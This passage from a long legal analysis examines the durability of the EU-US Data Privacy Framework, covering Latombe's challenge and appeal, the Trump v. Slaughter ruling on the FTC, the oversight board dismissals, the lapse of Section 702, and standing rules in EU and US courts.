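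It also explained that the regulation binds the government because the Attorney General has delegated the power to rule on these complaints to the review court and cannot exercise it while that court exists. Under US Supreme Court precedent, such a delegation binds the executive for as long as the regulation remains in force.

This last condition is the weak point, because the regulation constrains the Attorney General only until an Attorney General repeals it. Congress would have to pass a bill to repeal a statute. The difference may not matter at all to a complainant today, but it matters a lot for judging whether the protection will still exist in five years.

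### Bulk collection with review only afterwards

American law lets agencies collect data in bulk as it travels from Europe without prior approval from a judge or independent authority. Latombe argued that EU law requires such approval.

In Schrems II, the Court of Justice objected that no judge supervised collection under Executive Order 12333. Latombe took this to require prior approval. The General Court held that it required, at a minimum, judicial review afterwards, and that the Data Protection Review Court now provides this.

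He also relied on other rulings. In October 2020 the Court of Justice had required prior review before French authorities could make telecoms companies collect data on terrorism suspects in real time. The General Court considered that a different situation, and said the same of a 2024 ruling on tracing people who share pirated files online.

The European Court of Human Rights gave him a better argument. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), a case about British interception, that court described bulk interception as a process in four stages:

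1. The agency intercepts and briefly keeps communications in bulk.
2. It applies selectors to find the ones that may be of interest.
3. Analysts examine those.
4. The agency keeps the results and uses or shares them.

It held that safeguards matter more as the process goes on and that several of them together make such a system acceptable. One was approval from an independent authority at the outset, when the agency defines the operation's purpose and scope.

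The General Court accepted that this ruling was relevant, but held that the missing approval did not make the American system inadequate. Latombe's case concerned only the first stage, where safeguards are least needed, and American law had other safeguards, including clear rules on when agencies may collect data in bulk, the review court, inspectors general and congressional committees.

This is hard to reconcile with the Strasbourg ruling, which required independent approval at the beginning of the process. An agency can't be excused from that requirement just because the beginning is less intrusive. The reply to Latombe has to depend on the other American safeguards being strong enough to make up for the gap. Review by the Data Protection Review Court is a limited substitute because it starts only when someone complains, and people rarely know that an agency has collected their data.

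The EDPB had stressed the importance of prior approval in its February 2023 opinion on the draft decision. The General Court replied that the opinion was not binding and that the board itself had said the assessment depended on all the circumstances, including the review available afterwards.

Latombe also objected that the president can secretly add purposes for bulk collection. The General Court answered that additions must respond to new threats to national security, that the Director normally publishes them, and that the order's other safeguards apply even to an unpublished purpose. This is true, but Europeans would still have no way of knowing about an unpublished addition.

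### Automated decisions and the 2023 cut-off

Latombe also objected that the Commission's decision has no rule on automated decisions by companies. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by computer, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The General Court found that the GDPR would still apply in most cases, because the company making the decision would usually be in the EU, working for an EU company, or offering services to people in the EU. It found that American laws on credit, employment, housing and insurance gave similar protection in the remaining cases. Latombe replied that the Commission's evidence came from a 2018 study, which predated the rapid growth of AI services. The court noted that a 2019 Commission report had confirmed the study's finding that such decisions were rare, but this does little to answer a complaint about what happened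 after 2018.

The General Court assessed the framework on the facts and law of July 2023, as EU courts usually do when asked directly to annul an act. It therefore could not count the Trump administration's actions since January 2025 against the framework, and it left the Commission to respond to later changes in American law. This approach is in tension with Schrems I, in which the Court of Justice told judges to take later events into account, though that case had come from a national court.

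### The court's words and the order's meaning

Defenders of the framework argue that the order fixes each defect the Court of Justice named in 2020. Their argument is strong on the ombudsperson but weaker on the limits on surveillance.

| Defect named in Schrems II | Response in 2022 | General Court in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No clear limits on bulk collection | Six permitted uses, and only where targeting will not do | Clear enough |
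| No limits in Section 702 | Necessity, proportionality and listed objectives | Not examined |
| No rights Europeans can enforce | Complaints to the officer and the review court | Sufficient on the points Latombe raised |
| Ombudsperson could be dismissed at will | Judges removable only for cause | Remedied |
| Ombudsperson could not bind the agencies | Binding decisions | Remedied |

Because of how Latombe argued his case, the General Court did not examine Section 702. He claimed that it allowed bulk collection, and the court set the point aside as irrelevant because the section allows only targeted collection. The court described the statute correctly, but the Court of Justice had condemned Section 702 in 2020 for reasons unrelated to bulk collection. The General Court's judgment therefore does not settle whether Executive Order 14086 has fixed the problems that the Court of Justice found.

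Critics say the order copies the court's words without their EU meaning, and its text partly supports them. The Court of Justice allows only what is *strictly* necessary. Under the order, collection counts as necessary if an agency reasonably judges that it will advance a priority set by the executive. This can be so even when the agency could get the same information elsewhere, for example because a second source would help confirm it. The order also tells agencies to keep collection "as tailored as feasible", a phrase from the 2014 presidential directive that did not satisfy the Court of Justice in Schrems II.

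American judges would settle any dispute over what "necessary" or "proportionate" requires. The review court must follow US Supreme Court decisions, including those on deference to national security officials.

The order still requires agencies to weigh foreigners' privacy in every collection decision and to document their reasons, and a complaint can now lead to a binding ruling that they broke these rules. EU law also requires only essential equivalence, which leaves room for different definitions. But Latombe did not press whether the order's definition of necessity is close enough, so that question remains open. Nor did he ask whether a reply that neither confirms nor denies surveillance can satisfy Article 47, which also guarantees a fair and public hearing.

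noyb called his case "a rather narrow challenge". In November 2026 Louisa Klingvall of the Commission called it "very wide", as Duball reported. It was wide in its range of subjects, which extended to automated decisions and data security, but narrow on surveillance.

### The appeal

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), the published notice of the appeal, he argues that the General Court was wrong on four points:

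- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make it independent.
- A tribunal that the executive creates is not "established by law", however good its safeguards.
- Bulk collection needs prior approval from a judge or independent authority.
- The president's power to add purposes for bulk collection in secret breaches the right to privacy, and the General Court's reasoning on this was contradictory.

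The appeal concentrates on government access and leaves out automated decisions. Latombe wants the Court of Justice to annul the Commission's decision or, failing that, to send the case back to the General Court.

The consequences would depend on which argument succeeded. If the Court of Justice required prior approval for bulk collection, a president could in principle add it by amending the order. If it held that the review court must rest on a statute, Congress would have to pass one, and redrafting by the White House or the Commission would not be enough. The argument about "law" is therefore the greatest threat to the framework, and the court's 2022 explanation of the phrase gives Latombe some support. But the General Court's reading fits the principle that other countries may protect people by different means.

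As of 19 November 2026, Latombe was still waiting for a ruling, according to Duball. Schrems had said in August that his lawyers were drafting a separate challenge, based partly on the Supreme Court's ruling about the FTC, but he had not yet filed it.

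## Can the third framework outlast changes in American law?

The Data Privacy Framework is still in force after three changes in American law and institutions since January 2025. President Trump removed the Democratic members of a surveillance oversight board, the Supreme Court let presidents dismiss FTC commissioners at will, and Congress let Section 702 lapse. When the European Commission approved the framework, it relied on its understanding of the board, the FTC and Section 702, and its adequacy decision still describes them as they stood in July 2023. The framework will last only while the Commission and the Court of Justice consider American data protection adequate.

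### The oversight board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a US agency that examines the government's counterterrorism work, including surveillance. Congress created it on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission. It has five seats, and members serve six-year terms.

The board's main role in the framework is to review each year how the officer and the judges handle Europeans' complaints and whether the agencies obey their rulings. Executive Order 14086 encourages this review, and the board would then publish its conclusions. The board does not decide complaints itself, but its members can look at the classified files to see whether the system works, which the hotel guest in Lisbon cannot tell from her standard reply.

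JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reported that on 21 January 2025 the White House asked two of the board's three Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days. They did not, and the White House dismissed them and the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the orders accused none of them of wrongdoing. The removals left the board with one member, and it needs three for a quorum.

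LeBlanc and Felten sued. In May 2025 a federal judge, Reggie Walton, ruled the dismissals illegal and ordered the government to reinstate both men (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order. It then put the case on hold because the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the dispute about the FTC (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The case was apparently still undecided on 13 November 2026, when James urged the court to side with the board (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

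The former members have a better argument than the FTC's commissioners had. The board investigates and reports, but cannot fine anyone or issue rules. In its FTC ruling, the Supreme Court kept an older principle that a body may be independent of the president if it has only investigative and informative powers and assists Congress. The government can answer that the board belongs to the executive branch, and that Congress never clearly limited the president's power to dismiss its members.

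Even a win for the two men would not restore the old board. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ordered that one of them could serve until 29 January 2026 at the latest, because his term had already expired. That date passed while the judges were waiting for the Supreme Court, and his right to the seat ended.

The board was still not fully staffed in July 2026, according to TACD (2026), a coalition of American and European consumer groups. The coalition told the Commission that this left Europeans without effective redress. That overstates the problem, because the officer and the review court can handle a complaint without the board. But Europeans have lost an outside check on whether those two bodies handle complaints properly.

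### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, he gave no specific cause and wrote to one of them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Both sued, but Bedoya later resigned and dropped out of the lawsuit.

In 1935, in Humphrey's Executor, the Supreme Court upheld the legal limit on removing FTC commissioners. It overruled that precedent on 29 June 2026, reasoning that the FTC uses executive power when it makes rules, brings cases and decides them, and that the president must therefore control the people who use it.

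The Commission's 2023 decision had described the FTC as independent and cited the limit on removing its commissioners. Within hours of the ruling, noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* called on the Commission to withdraw the decision in an orderly way. The group counted 259 places where the decision relies on the FTC, but its legal argument matters more. noyb argues that because the EU treaties and the Charter require an independent authority to supervise data protection, a country with essentially equivalent protection must have one too.

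Max Noll made this argument more fully on Verfassungsblog. The GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether the other country has an independent supervisory authority. In a 2010 case against Germany, the Court of Justice held that regulators must be free from government influence even if they supervise only private companies. The Supreme Court did not squarely decide whether a president can give the FTC direct orders, but Noll thinks the president's power to dismiss commissioners is enough to end the agency's independence by the European standard.

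Europe's data protection regulators were more cautious. In a letter of 31 July, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), asked the Commission to "closely assess" whether the ruling affects the framework, but did not ask for its suspension. Sullivan, in *Why the EDPB's Letter May Ultimately Strengthen, Not Weaken*, argues that a review could strengthen the framework if the Commission explained why protection is still adequate. His employer, BBB National Programs, sells services to companies in the framework, but his point is sound. According to Duball, it was still unclear in November how the Commission had responded to the letter.

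That month Alex Greenstein of the Commerce Department said he saw no practical impact from the ruling. He said the FTC could still enforce companies' promises, and that its existing settlements and its commitments to the European Commission still stood. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission largely agreed, and added that the ruling mainly concerned companies' conduct, not government access to data.

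Both officials described what the FTC has the power to do, but the European objection is about whether it can use that power against the president's wishes. Suppose the cloud company used the Lisbon guest's diagnosis for advertising, and its owner was a friend of the president. The FTC could still bring a case, but the commissioners who voted for it could lose their jobs the next day. In Schrems II, the ombudsperson's lack of protection against dismissal was enough for the Court of Justice, without proof that anyone had interfered with the ombudsperson's work.

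The officials have one good argument from history, which is that since 2000 the Commission has accepted the Department of Transportation as the enforcer for airlines, although the president can dismiss its secretary at any time. The Court of Justice has never objected, but nobody has asked it to rule on the point.

### Does the ruling reach the Data Protection Review Court?

If Slaughter also let the president dismiss the review court's judges at will, the damage would be much greater, because the court struck down both earlier arrangements over government access. Christakis, Propp and Swire, in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, argue that it does not. The three law scholars had proposed this kind of design in 2022, so they are defending their own idea. They give three reasons:

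1. The Supreme Court struck down a limit that Congress had placed on the president. The executive placed the limits on the review court's judges itself. In United States v. Nixon, the Supreme Court held that a Justice Department regulation giving authority to the Watergate prosecutor bound the executive for as long as it remained in force, and the majority in Slaughter cited that case with approval.
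2. The majority left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court.
3. The Attorney General appoints the review court's judges to a narrow job, which makes them "inferior officers". The majority did not overrule the precedents that allow such officers protection against dismissal.

Other cases make the second and third reasons less secure. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, ruled that two immigration judges, who also work in the Justice Department, were inferior officers whom the president could dismiss at will. The full Federal Circuit has agreed to review that decision, according to Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge*. The day after Slaughter, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board who was dismissed even though her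 work was deciding cases, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. That refusal does not decide whether other adjudicators can be dismissed, however, and neither dispute concerns limits that the executive placed on itself.

The first reason is therefore the strongest, but it holds only while the executive keeps its own rules in place. noyb objects that President Trump can change Executive Order 14086 at any moment. Christakis and colleagues reply that the Attorney General could repeal the regulation that established the review court only through a public procedure and by giving reasons. This would warn the Commission, whose adequacy decision depends on the regulation staying in place.

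A president might also ignore a rule without repealing it. Noll points out that the removed members of the oversight board say their dismissal violated Executive Order 14086 itself. Almost two years later, no court has put them back to work. A rule that binds the executive in theory offers less protection if courts take that long to enforce it.

The ruling also complicates Latombe's argument that the review court needs a statute. If Congress protected the judges by statute, the government could attack that protection as another limit on the president. According to Christakis and colleagues, the designers chose an executive order partly to avoid such a challenge. An executive order may therefore be the safest legal form under the American constitution, even though it looks the weakest to a European court.

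### Repair by executive order

Noll suggests repairing the FTC the same way. The president could issue an order promising not to dismiss commissioners without cause, or at least guaranteeing the independence of the staff who handle European data. The order would bind the executive until a president publicly repealed it, and it would not conflict with Slaughter because Congress would not be involved.

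The General Court recently accepted an executive order and a regulation as a sufficient basis for the review court, so the Commission could cite that judgment to defend the repair. But if the Court of Justice overturns the judgment because the executive cannot create an independent body by its own rules, the repair would probably fail for the same reason.

The political obstacle is greater. President Trump would have to give up, for the benefit of Europeans, a power that his administration just won in the Supreme Court. Noll himself thinks the odds are low, because the solution requires good faith and he sees little of it on either side. A later president could also withdraw the order. The order would make the FTC about as independent as the review court, which is more independence than the FTC has now but much less than Congress gave it in 1914.

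### The lapse of Section 702

The end of Section 702 is a different kind of change because Congress removed a surveillance power rather than a safeguard, though not with the intention of helping Europeans. Democrats refused to extend the law after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who worked on mortgages, as acting intelligence director. Some Republicans wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. On 11 June 2026 the House rejected a short extension, with 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats against it, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). The law lapsed the next day. Trump then said he would approve a renewal only together with an unrelated elections bill.

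Collection continues until 17 March 2027 under the one-year approval that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court gave in March 2026. Roll Call noted that nobody had tested in court whether such an approval outlives the statute. Precedent suggests it does. According to the Congressional Research Service, when an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, the surveillance court held that it could still make a company comply.

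The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated that US intelligence agencies had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

If Congress does nothing before March, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would meet much of the objection in Schrems II that no court checked individual targets. The government would also find it much harder to target the guest in Lisbon through her cloud company.

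But the agencies might find another legal basis for surveillance. On 6 June the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap. Surveillance under such an order could fall entirely outside the surveillance court's oversight. Europeans would then depend even more on Executive Order 14086, whose limits the president can change.

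Renewal looks more likely than it did in the summer. In November the intelligence director, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to do so before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms, according to Sledge. Supporters want to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. More than 25 civil society groups objected on 12 November. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, and it was still open in an account published on 4 December.

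The main reform under debate would not help Europeans, because the proposed warrant covers only searches for Americans' communications. A less prominent Senate bill might help them by narrowing the definition of the companies that the government can compel to hand over foreigners' data.

### Why the Commission has been slow to act

The GDPR requires the Commission to monitor developments in any country whose data protection it has found adequate, and to review each decision at least every four years. If the available information shows that protection is no longer adequate, the Commission must repeal, amend or suspend the decision as far as necessary, and open talks with the other government. It can suspend all or part of the decision. The Commission itself judges when protection has fallen too far, and its duty to act does not begin while its assessment is "ongoing", as Klingvall put it.

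The European Commission has reasons to delay any suspension of the framework. Each change in American law is still legally unsettled. The appeals court has yet to rule on the oversight board, the Supreme Court left questions open about the FTC, and Congress may restore Section 702 within weeks. The Commission is also defending its adequacy decision before the Court of Justice, and suspending it now would concede much of the case. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks suspension or repeal is unlikely in the current geopolitical context.

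Suspending the framework would also draw immediate complaints from more than 3,700 companies, whereas if the Commission wrongly keeps it, most of the people who lose protection will never know. The Commission was similarly cautious about suspending Safe Harbor after the Snowden disclosures.

Withdrawal might be less disruptive than it was in 2020, when the court's objections to American surveillance also threatened transfers under standard contractual clauses. Christakis and colleagues argue that if the framework fell because of the FTC alone, companies could keep using the clauses, because these never depended on the FTC and the limits in Executive Order 14086 protect data however it is transferred. Wilson Sonsini is less sure, and advises companies to consider the FTC's position when they assess transfers under the clauses. Small companies would still have to pay for those assessments.

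The Commission could also act without ending the framework. TACD asked it to publish a plan for what would happen if the conditions for adequacy were no longer met. The Commission could set a date for finishing its assessment, or tell the US government that it will suspend the part of the decision that relies on the FTC unless the president issues an order like the one Noll describes. American officials would then have a reason to make a concession that nobody has yet required of them.

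## How can one person undo an arrangement between governments?

A person whose data a company sends to the United States can challenge the Data Privacy Framework by arguing that the transfer breaches their Charter rights, even if the Commission never withdraws the framework. If that argument reaches the Court of Justice and succeeds, the court invalidates the Commission decision behind the framework for the whole EU. American laws and promises do not change, but companies lose the decision that let them rely on those promises.

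Schrems reached the court through the Irish regulator and the Irish courts. Latombe sued the Commission directly, under different rules.

### From a complaint to the Court of Justice

Suppose the hotel guest in Lisbon wants to attack the framework itself:

1. She complains to Portugal's data protection authority that the hotel sends her messages to a country that does not protect them.
2. The authority investigates. It will probably reject her complaint, because the Commission's decision binds it.
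3. She takes the authority to a Portuguese court. She can also go there if the authority fails to decide in time. In Austria, for example, the limit is six months, according to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).
4. If the judges doubt that the Commission's decision is valid, they must put the question to the Court of Justice under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). They cannot strike down an EU act themselves.
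5. The Court of Justice hears the parties, the Commission and any member states that want to take part, and then rules.
6. The case returns to Lisbon, where the Portuguese judges apply the answer to her complaint.

She does not control the fourth step. A judge who has no doubts about the validity of the Commission's decision can dismiss her case, although a court whose rulings she cannot appeal generally has to refer the question. But she can challenge the decision at any time, and Schrems complained almost thirteen years after the Commission approved Safe Harbor.

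She could also skip the regulator and sue the hotel in a civil court, which could refer the same question. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that Schrems has said his next case might be a suit of this kind, seeking an injunction against one company. According to noyb, such lawsuits usually cost more than complaints, but they avoid the procedure in which regulators from several countries must agree on a decision.

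### Suing the Commission directly

Article 263 TFEU lets people ask the General Court to annul an EU act. They have two months from its publication, or from the day they were notified or learned of it. *Sag T-553/23*, from the Publications Office of the EU, dates Latombe's suit to 6 September 2023, 58 days after the Commission adopted the framework.

Someone to whom the act is not addressed must normally show that it concerns them directly and individually. Direct concern means that the act itself changes their legal position and that no one else has a real choice about how to apply it. Individual concern is much harder to show. In Plaumann, a 1963 case about a German importer of clementines, the Court of Justice required something that sets the applicant apart from everyone else. Importing clementines was not enough, because anyone could do it. The same reasoning would exclude almost all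 of the hundreds of millions of Europeans who use online services that send their data to America.

Since 2009, showing direct concern has been enough to challenge some general EU acts that need no further implementing measures. Individuals and campaign groups still often fail to meet the rules for bringing a case. In 2017, the General Court rejected Digital Rights Ireland's direct challenge to Privacy Shield without considering the campaign group's arguments on surveillance, because the group could not show a legal interest of its own and could not sue on behalf of its supporters.

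Member states and the European Parliament do not have to pass this test. Parliament objected to both Safe Harbor and the current framework and could have asked the court to annul either. Fahey (2025), in *Strategic litigation and EU law on cross-border data tranfers*, notes that Parliament has rarely brought important cases about data transfers despite opposing them, leaving others to bring those cases.

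### How the General Court passed over standing

Latombe therefore had to prove both that the framework affected him and that it was unlawful. The General Court never decided whether he had proved the first point. It went straight to his arguments "in the interest of administration of justice", as IAPP reported. EU courts can skip this question when they are going to dismiss a case anyway, but to annul the decision, a court would first have to find that the applicant was entitled to sue.

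The shortcut gave the Commission a judgment in favour of the framework's substance and gave Latombe the chance to appeal on substance. Caitlin Fennessy, a former Privacy Shield director for the US government who now works at IAPP, called the ruling a major victory for transatlantic data flows, but warned that an appeal could put adequacy "front and center" at the Court of Justice. If Latombe wins there, the question of standing will return, because one of the two courts must settle it before annulling the adequacy decision.

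Leaving the question open also protects other challengers. Under the 1994 TWD ruling, people who clearly could have sued directly within the two-month limit cannot challenge the same act later through a national court. If the General Court had held that every user of an American online service may sue directly, the guest in Lisbon might have lost her route through a national court when the limit expired in September 2023.

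The choice of route also affects which evidence a court can consider. The General Court's July 2023 cut-off does not apply when a national court refers a question, so a new reference could easily include the change at the FTC. That change is much harder to raise in Latombe's appeal, which can cover only points of law, and none of his four grounds mentions the FTC.

### How long the cases took

| Case | Start | Reached an EU court | Ruling | Months from start to ruling |
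|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schrems I | Complaint, June 2013 | July 2014 | 6 October 2015 | 27 |
| Schrems II | Rewritten complaint, December 2015 | May 2018 | 16 July 2020 | 55 |
| Latombe, General Court | Direct action, 6 September 2023 | Same day | 3 September 2025 | 24 |
| Latombe, appeal | 31 October 2025 | Same day | Pending | 13 so far |

Schrems II was the slowest mainly because it spent 29 months in Ireland before the High Court referred it to the Court of Justice, which took another 26 months. Latombe avoided the national stage by suing directly in the EU courts, but that route has two levels, and he still has no final ruling after 39 months.

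The case that ended Privacy Shield began about seven months before the Commission adopted it. Privacy Shield still lasted four years.

### Who sues, and with what means

Max Schrems was a law student in Vienna who had studied in the United States when he began complaining about Facebook in 2011. The Irish regulator brought the second case. It shared his doubts about standard contractual clauses, so it sued both Facebook and Schrems in the Irish High Court to have the question referred to the EU's Court of Justice.

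Schrems's group noyb, short for "none of your business", still had modest means in 2025. According to its annual report, it took in €1.56 million and spent €1.28 million, about €1 million of it on staff. It spent less than €50,000 on outside lawyers, court fees and other project costs. It employed 20 people, and Schrems ran it without pay. By October 2026 noyb had 5,560 supporting members and 408 pending cases.

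A small group can have this much effect because a complaint obliges a regulator to investigate, a national judge can refer the question to the EU Court of Justice, and one ruling there applies in every member state. The group puts its effort into choosing cases about practices that affect many people, and it compares the fees, speed and expertise of regulators and courts before deciding where to file.

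noyb itself has not been a party to the great transfer cases. Fahey points out that Schrems brought them in his own name, and that their number is small compared with the attention they get. noyb mostly works below that level. A month after Schrems II it filed 101 complaints about transfers to the United States, all with national regulators.

Philippe Latombe had no such organisation supporting him. The Official Journal of the European Union lists two lawyers for him in the appeal. A headline on Computerworld's *Schrems II* page reported that Microsoft was joining the EU case to save the agreement.

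Latombe's defeat shows the risk of letting anyone sue. One of noyb's rules is to pick cases it is likely to win, because "lost cases can backfire". Lawfare suggested that the 2025 judgment might reflect the weakness of Latombe's arguments more than the strength of the framework. Even so, the Commission can now cite the judgment, and later challengers will have to explain why their cases should end differently.

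### noyb's planned challenge

On 30 June 2026, the day after the Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC, noyb announced that it would file a lawsuit "in the coming weeks" so that the Court of Justice could annul the framework. It expected a final decision to take two to three years. In noyb's letter to the Commission the same day, *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), Schrems called litigation a last resort and asked instead for an orderly repeal with transition periods, to spare companies the "compliance cliff" that followed the two earlier judgments.

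The German newspaper taz reported that he had announced a suit at the Court of Justice (Rath (2026), in *Datentransfers in die USA*). He cannot file one there himself, because individuals' direct actions start in the General Court. The two-month deadline for challenging the 2023 decision passed long ago, so any new case has to begin with a national regulator or court.

Duball reports in *EDPB requests review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework following Trump v. Slaughter* that, after the European regulators' letter of 31 July, Schrems said noyb was "actively working on a lawsuit". In late October, the announcements on noyb's front page were about other matters, such as five complaints against the AI training company Scale AI. If noyb files at the end of 2026 and the case takes the two to three years it estimates, the Court of Justice will rule between late 2028 and late 2029.

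The Court of Justice already has another reference before it, thirteen questions that the Brussels Court of Appeal sent in November 2025 about FATCA, an American law that makes foreign banks report accounts held by Americans. According to PPC Land (2026), a news site on the advertising industry, the case concerns whether the framework can cover the resulting data transfers. That is a narrower question than whether the framework is valid.

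### Why American courts turn such people away

Standing in an American federal court requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. They had sued on the day it became law in 2008, arguing that they regularly spoke to people abroad whom the agencies were likely to target. The Supreme Court rejected the case by five votes to four. An injury had to be "certainly impending", and the majority counted five things that would all have to happen first:

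- the government would target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts
- it would use Section 702 and not some other power
- the surveillance court would approve
- the agencies would succeed in collecting the messages
- the plaintiffs' own conversations would be among them.

Some plaintiffs had flown abroad to talk in person because they feared interception. The majority replied that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never come. It also said that these plaintiffs could not sue just because nobody else might be able to.

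Snowden's disclosures came just over three months later, but they did not make it much easier to challenge surveillance in court. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, persuaded an appeals court that its claim of being watched was plausible, but it lost in 2021 because the government successfully argued that the case would expose state secrets.

Schrems had no better proof than Amnesty had that the NSA had read his messages, and the Irish regulator rejected his complaint partly for that reason. The Court of Justice held that an interference with privacy does not require proof of harm. In Europe his complaint was about the transfer, and he could show that Facebook sent his data to America, so the court could examine American law without deciding what any agency had done to him.

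A European could bring Section 702 before judges in Luxembourg more easily than an American could in Washington. Many American officials regard that as unfair to their agencies. A European might answer that someone has to be able to ask a court whether the law is good enough, and that under the Supreme Court's rule often no one can.

### Why the Commission keeps approving frameworks that may fall

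An adequacy decision is valid until a court strikes it down, which takes years. The Commission would therefore gain a long period of lawful transfers by adopting one, even if it expected to lose in court. The three frameworks were in force for a combined total of about 270 of the roughly 316 months between July 2000 and early December 2026, or 85% of the time, despite two defeats in court.

When the Commission loses in court, the consequences fall mostly on others. Nobody fines the Commission for approving an unlawful framework. Companies have had to rearrange their transfers after each judgment, but in practice they have faced few consequences for transfers they made before it. Ireland's fine on Meta, for instance, was only for later transfers.

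Refusing to adopt a framework would hurt companies immediately. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told IAPP that annulment would have brought uncertainty and "significant complexity". Duball reported that in April 2026 the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, said there was "too much at stake" to let the framework slip. Schrems thinks that the Commission is acting as a political body that wants to avoid provoking President Trump, and that it will ignore the problem until the court forces it to act. When Latombe lost in 2025, Schrems said the Commission "may have gained another year".

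The Commission may have acted in good faith. It negotiated real changes before adopting the third framework, and the General Court agreed that they were enough on the points Latombe raised. But the Commission has the same incentive to adopt a decision whether or not it believes its own findings. An official who is 40% confident that a decision will survive a court challenge has good reason to adopt it.

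### Did litigation improve the safeguards or postpone the conflict?

Defenders of the lawsuits can point to the remedies against surveillance, which grew stronger with each framework. Kenneth Propp, a law scholar at Georgetown, told IAPP that the two sides designed the latest safeguards specifically to meet the Court of Justice's standard. Fahey sees an unprecedented convergence between EU and American law in the cases and the framework that followed.

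Some of the progress had other causes. President Obama's 2014 directive came before either judgment. The ombudsperson and the review court are better evidence of the judgments' effect, because the US created each in response to a specific defeat in Luxembourg.

noyb takes the opposite view and describes the third framework as largely a copy of the two that fell. That is unfair to the review court but closer to the truth about collection. Through all three rounds, Congress never gave foreigners the clear limits in Section 702 that the court found missing. Presidents supplied limits by order instead, and could do so without winning a vote. The governments thus settled the parts of the dispute that a president could settle alone and left the rest for the next lawsuit.

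The dispute may now be harder to settle. In its letter to the Commission, noyb argues that the FTC ruling put the US constitution in conflict with the EU treaties over the independence of regulators. On this view, the conflict would outlast the Trump administration, because ending it would take either a unanimous change to the EU treaties or a new reading of the US constitution. The claim is too sweeping, since the Supreme Court left room for some independent bodies and the EU requires only essentially equivalent protection. But negotiators cannot solve the problem it identifies simply by writing better assurances.

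Litigation therefore improved the remedies but did much less to make them permanent. Postponement also gave Europeans a complaint system they would otherwise have lacked, and gave companies years in which to trade. The drawback is that each framework depends more on presidential orders than the one before, so a later president can undo more of it.

### Why nobody has toppled the decisions for Japan and Britain

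By late 2024 the Commission had recognised fifteen countries and territories as providing adequate data protection, according to Fahey, including Japan in January 2019 and the United Kingdom in June 2021. The Court of Justice has struck down adequacy decisions only for the United States.

The simplest explanation is that the court can rule only on cases that reach it. Fahey finds that Schrems has focused almost exclusively on America. noyb also filed complaints in 2025 about transfers to China by TikTok, AliExpress and others, but China has no adequacy decision to strike down. American companies hold far more European data than Japanese or British ones, and Snowden's documents gave Schrems evidence about American surveillance that has no equivalent for Japan.

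The British case suggests that law matters too. Britain intercepts communications in bulk, and Snowden's documents described its programmes as well as America's. The Commission first had to judge British surveillance laws after Brexit, because EU members need no adequacy decision. But British law addresses Latombe's main objections. A judicial commissioner must approve a bulk interception warrant before it takes effect, and an Act of Parliament created the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. Britain also remains bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. The Commission set its decision to expire after four years and has since extended it, so Britain has to qualify for renewal.

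Japan has an independent, statutory data protection commission and adopted extra binding rules for data from Europe. Japan and the EU recognised each other's data protection at the same time, so both have something to lose if the arrangement ends. Someone might still challenge the practice of Japanese companies voluntarily handing data to the police without a warrant.

These features make both decisions easier to defend than Privacy Shield was, but no judge has tested them. The decision on Japan has lasted almost eight years and the one on Britain more than five, which is weak evidence that they are valid, because Safe Harbor had lasted longer than either when Schrems complained to the Irish regulator.

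## Would a treaty have lasted longer?

A treaty would have made it somewhat harder for a US president to withdraw the American promises behind the data frameworks, but it would not have protected the frameworks from the Court of Justice. Since 2004 the EU has negotiated several binding agreements on passenger, bank and police data. The court stopped two of them, and the European Parliament rejected a third.

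Either side can undo the current framework alone, and the United States could do so by revoking Executive Order 14086. A treaty is an attractive remedy because it would bind both governments under international law, and treaties usually require a party to give notice before withdrawing.

In international law, a treaty is any binding written agreement between governments, but in American constitutional law the word covers only agreements that two-thirds of the senators present have approved. The EU-US agreements described here are treaties only in the international sense, because none of them went to the Senate for approval.

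### Passenger records

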